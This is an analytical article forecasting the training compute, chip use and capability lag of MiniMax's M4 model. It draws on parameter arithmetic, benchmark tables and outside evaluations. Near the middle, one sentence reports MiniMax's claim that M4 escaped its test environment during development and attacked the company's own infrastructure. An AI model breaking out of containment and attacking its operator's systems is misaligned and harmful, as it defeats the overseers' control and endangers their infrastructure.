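MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December 2026, with 2.74 trillion total and 66 billion active parameters. In the first few days, outsiders had only MiniMax's launch post, its technical report, press coverage and a handful of private tests. About that much evidence is usually available when a new model launches, and it is enough for a forecast with a wide range.

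### The developer and its means

MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in late 2021, had trained large models before M4. It pretrained M2, which has 230 billion total parameters, on 29.2 trillion tokens. M3, released in June 2026, has about 428 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, according to MiniMax. M4's pretraining run was almost certainly new. MiniMax could not simply have continued M3's training, because M4 has more than six times as many total parameters, and no published model has M4's dimensions. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting millions of answers from Claude, which raises doubts about its post-training but not about its ability to pretrain.

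MiniMax also had the money. It raised HK$4.8 billion ($614 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in January, according to ARY News' *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI*. At $2 per chip-hour and the H100 speed assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million. If final runs still take about 23 per cent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, as they did in the year to September 2025, the whole project would have cost roughly $80 million. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the scale of a 10,000-accelerator cluster. A cluster of that size is enough for a frontier-scale run if its chips are about as fast as H100s.

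It is less clear that MiniMax can do this again. Its shares had fallen by more than 90 per cent by November, 72news.ru reported. They rose by up to 48 per cent the day after M4's launch, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's coverage. Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited in the same article, thinks chip shortages could squeeze out smaller companies like MiniMax. MiniMax belongs on a list of current competitors, but a forecaster should check in a year whether it still does.

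### How large the run was

No token count for M4 was public by early December. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining needs about 25 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax also spent the equivalent of 20 per cent of pretraining compute on reinforcement learning. If that means FLOP, the two stages together would reach 10^25 with about 21 trillion pretraining tokens. If it means chip time, reinforcement learning added less than 20 per cent to the FLOP, because chips are less efficient at it.

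The table gives the compute for several plausible token counts, with the 20 per cent read as FLOP.

| Pretraining tokens | Reason to consider this number | Pretraining | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Moonshot used this many for K2 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 25 trillion | Pretraining alone reaches the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 29.2 trillion | MiniMax used this many for M2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
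| 33 trillion | DeepSeek used this many for V4 Pro | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 100 trillion | Upper limit of MiniMax's data collection | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |

The last row comes from the M3 announcement, in which MiniMax wrote that it could now scale its training data to "the order of 100 trillion tokens". That describes how much text its data system could supply, not how much it used. Training on that many tokens would have kept 10,000 H100s busy for about five months. According to The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax plans to launch giant 27 trillion parameter model*, Reuters reported in July that MiniMax was working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and might release it as early as the third quarter. About five months passed between that report and the launch, so a run that long would have left almost no time for reinforcement learning.

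A range of 20 to 60 trillion tokens is more realistic and gives a total of roughly 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a best guess of 1.4 × 10^25. The chance that M4 passed the 10^25 threshold, counting both stages, is about four in five.

### What a run of that size makes likely

By December 2026, matching the original GPT-4 would take 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP even at the slowest plausible rate of progress. M4 probably used about six times that, so it should be far better than GPT-4, though not necessarily close to today's best models.

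The Chinese blogger 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it trained this year took less than 10^26 FLOP. If the best of them used close to that much, M4 had about a seventh of the compute. Testers have still found that Chinese models with similar compute deficits are only months behind.

Those measured lags are a better starting point than the compute ratio. V4 Pro, whose pretraining took roughly as much compute, was eight months behind in CAISI's tests, and GLM-5.2 was six months behind. Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14. Before looking at M4's scores, a forecaster could expect a lag of about seven months.

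### What outsiders can check, and when

MiniMax launched M4 as a paid service and promised to publish the weights later. When it announced M3, it promised the weights within ten days, and it did publish them. It has set no date for M4's weights, but according to Mediasat it hopes to publish them within a few weeks, after safety reviews.

Anyone can already test M4's answers, speed and price through the paid service. Outsiders can't inspect the architecture yet, but they can check whether the published numbers fit together. Park (2026), in *MiniMax M4 출시*, summarises the technical report. M4 has 68 layers, and 64 of them contain 384 experts each, plus one that every token uses. A token passes through four of the 384, which leaves 380 idle in each of the 64 layers. Those idle experts should account for the difference between total and active parameters:

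(2.74 trillion − 66 billion) ÷ (64 × 380) ≈ 110 million parameters per expert

M4's layers are 7,168 numbers wide. If each expert consists of the usual three grids, the other side of each grid must be about 5,110. Developers tend to choose multiples of 1,024, and the nearest one, 5,120, gives a total of 2.744 trillion, which rounds to the published number. The configuration file should list a number close to 5,120. A very different number would mean MiniMax builds its experts in an unusual way or one of the published figures is wrong.

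Once MiniMax releases the weights, outsiders can also compare them with other models' weights and repeat the speed tests. They should check whether the public model matches the one behind the launch scores, because MiniMax reduced M4's hacking ability in the public version. It plans a separate Cyber edition for approved security researchers.

Even after MiniMax publishes the weights, outsiders will have to take its word for some claims, such as the 20 per cent share for reinforcement learning. Unless MiniMax shares its logs, they will also have to take its word that M4 escaped its test environment during development and attacked the company's own infrastructure.

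### Running on Huawei chips is not training on them

Many headlines about M4 concerned Huawei. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT produces three times as much text per chip as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, when each user receives 100 tokens per second. The Huawei chip has 13 per cent of the GB300's computing power and half its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an AI chip.

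Most of the advantage probably comes from M4's design. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has read, and in long tasks the cache fills the HBM, so the chip can serve fewer users at once. MiniMax cut the cache per token to a quarter of its previous size and moved most of it to ordinary solid-state drives. The software predicts two layers ahead which parts of the cache the model will need and fetches them while the earlier layers are still calculating. M4 also uses about two-thirds as many active parameters as K3. A fair comparison of the chips would run M4 on both, but MiniMax compared its own model with outside figures for a rival's model. Park adds that above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT falls behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on the GB300.

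None of this identifies the training chips. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* describes M4 as "adapted for inference" on Chinese chips, meaning for running the finished model. MiniMax mentions "multiple chip platforms" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference without saying which it used for each. Reinforcement learning involves both running and training the model, which generates huge numbers of attempts before the developer updates its parameters. MiniMax may well have used Chinese chips to generate some of those attempts. No public evidence shows that it used them for pretraining, so M4 shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether Huawei's chips can handle a run of this size.

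### MiniMax's own scores

In the technical report, M4 is the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 benchmarks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. Park points out that several comparisons are unequal. On Code Arena, an automatic judge scored M4, while human voters scored its rivals. Another MiniMax model graded two finance benchmarks, and on OSWorld, a test of computer use, Claude Fable 5.2's score comes from a different set of tasks. Without these four benchmarks, M4 still leads on at least 23 of the other 26. The claim that M4 is among the best open-weight models looks sound, although M4 won't be open-weight until MiniMax releases the weights.

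MiniMax's own table shows M4 trailing the best closed models. M4 scored 33.0 per cent on the programming test FrontierCode-AA 2.0, where Fable 5.2 scored 48.8, and 44.0 on SWE-Marathon, where Fable 5.2 scored 73.3. According to Mediasat, the company admits that M4 is well behind the best models outside China. The admission is more credible because the company's shares had just collapsed, but it includes no estimate of the gap in months.

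MiniMax's previous launch is a reason for caution. In June, the company claimed that M3 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a flawed benchmark. M3 scores 19 on the current Artificial Analysis index, which uses newer and harder tests.

### Outside tests so far

Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* gives M4 a score of 47, the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro. 有机大橘子 counts 11 models above it, all closed. Fable 5.2 had a score of 65 in late November.

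Despite the tie, the two models' scores differ widely on individual tests. 凤凰网's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that M4 scored 33 per cent on FrontierCode-AA to K3.1 Pro's 25, but 56 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.1 to K3.1 Pro's 68. M4's 56 per cent does not show that it matches Fable 5.1, which had 55.8 in OpenAI's September table, because OpenAI used version 4.0 of the test. Comparing scores across the two versions would also put K3.1 Pro ten points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which no other evidence supports.

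Vals AI, which runs all its own evaluations and creates many of the tests, ranked M4 15th of 45 models with 61.65 per cent, according to Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA, diseñada para aprovechar los chips* (2026). On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed Astra at 63.13 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max at 58.16. If the index hasn't changed since then, M4 scored 1.48 points below Astra, which OpenAI had released three months earlier.

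The Artificial Analysis score gives a similar lag. On Raschka's tracker, the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro was Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. If M4 is as good as K3.1 Pro, it was three months behind closed models at release. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, conceded that even the next version, M4.1, might not surpass Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September.

### The tests to wait for

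The most useful test would be to run CAISI's nine benchmarks, above all PortBench, on the released weights. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, scored 60 per cent on PortBench, and GPT-5.5, which was out by the end of April, scored 78 per cent. A score near 60 would put M4 about ten months behind on that benchmark, and a score near 78 would put it about seven months behind. M4 generated 143 million tokens during Artificial Analysis' tests, twice the median for models in its price range, so it may do worse under CAISI's token budgets.

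Epoch AI's index would add a broader check. At the recent pace of improvement in the leading score, a model 4 points behind the leader is about three and a half months behind, and a model 12 points behind is about ten months behind. A test of hacking alone would be less useful because MiniMax deliberately weakened that skill in the public version.

### How far behind M4 is

The private tests suggest that M4 lags the leading models by about three months. But these tests use mostly public questions, and DeepSeek's table of such tests made V4 Pro look six months closer to the leaders than CAISI's evaluation did. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI ran M4 themselves, so a smaller correction of two to six months seems right. Adding it gives a lag of five to nine months, which is consistent with the starting estimate of seven months from similar models.

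M4 is therefore probably about seven months behind the best American models on sale, with an 80 per cent range of four to 11 months. The range is wider than either estimate alone would give because both rely on the same few earlier evaluations. M4 is almost certainly behind, but there is only about a one in three chance that the lag is between six and eight months.

A PortBench score clearly above 78 per cent, or a gap of less than 5 points on Epoch AI's index, would lower the estimated lag to about five months. The estimate should rise to nine or ten months if M4 scores 60 per cent or less on PortBench, or if the released weights do noticeably worse than the paid service. CAISI's results for K3.1 Pro would also help, because that model ties with M4 on the Artificial Analysis index. A token count would improve the compute estimate but barely change the estimated lag, since the tests measure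 ability directly.

The same questions apply to any new model:

| Question | Evidence | Common mistake | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained it, and was the run new? | Earlier models, company accounts, cluster size, comparison of weights | Counting an update as a new run | Credit the developer with post-training only |
| How much compute did it take? | Active parameters and tokens, or chips and time | Using total parameters | Give a range based on token counts for similar models |
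| What does that size make likely? | Measured lags of models with similar compute and dates | Treating 10^25 FLOP as a sign of a leading model | Start from the average lag for the country |
| Which claims can outsiders check? | Paid service now, weights and configuration file later | Trusting a figure because it is precise | Call it the developer's word and don't build on it |
| Which chips trained it? | A report that names the chips for each stage | Reading "runs on" as "trained on" | Draw no conclusion about the chips |
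| What do the developer's scores show? | Footnotes, missing rivals, number of questions | Comparing different harnesses or test versions | Give the scores little weight |
| What do outsiders find? | Private indexes first, then held-out tests | Judging the whole model by one skill | Add two to six months to the lag on public tests |
| How far behind is it? | Similar models' lags, adjusted for this model's results | Giving one number without a range | Keep the range wide and list the results that would change it |
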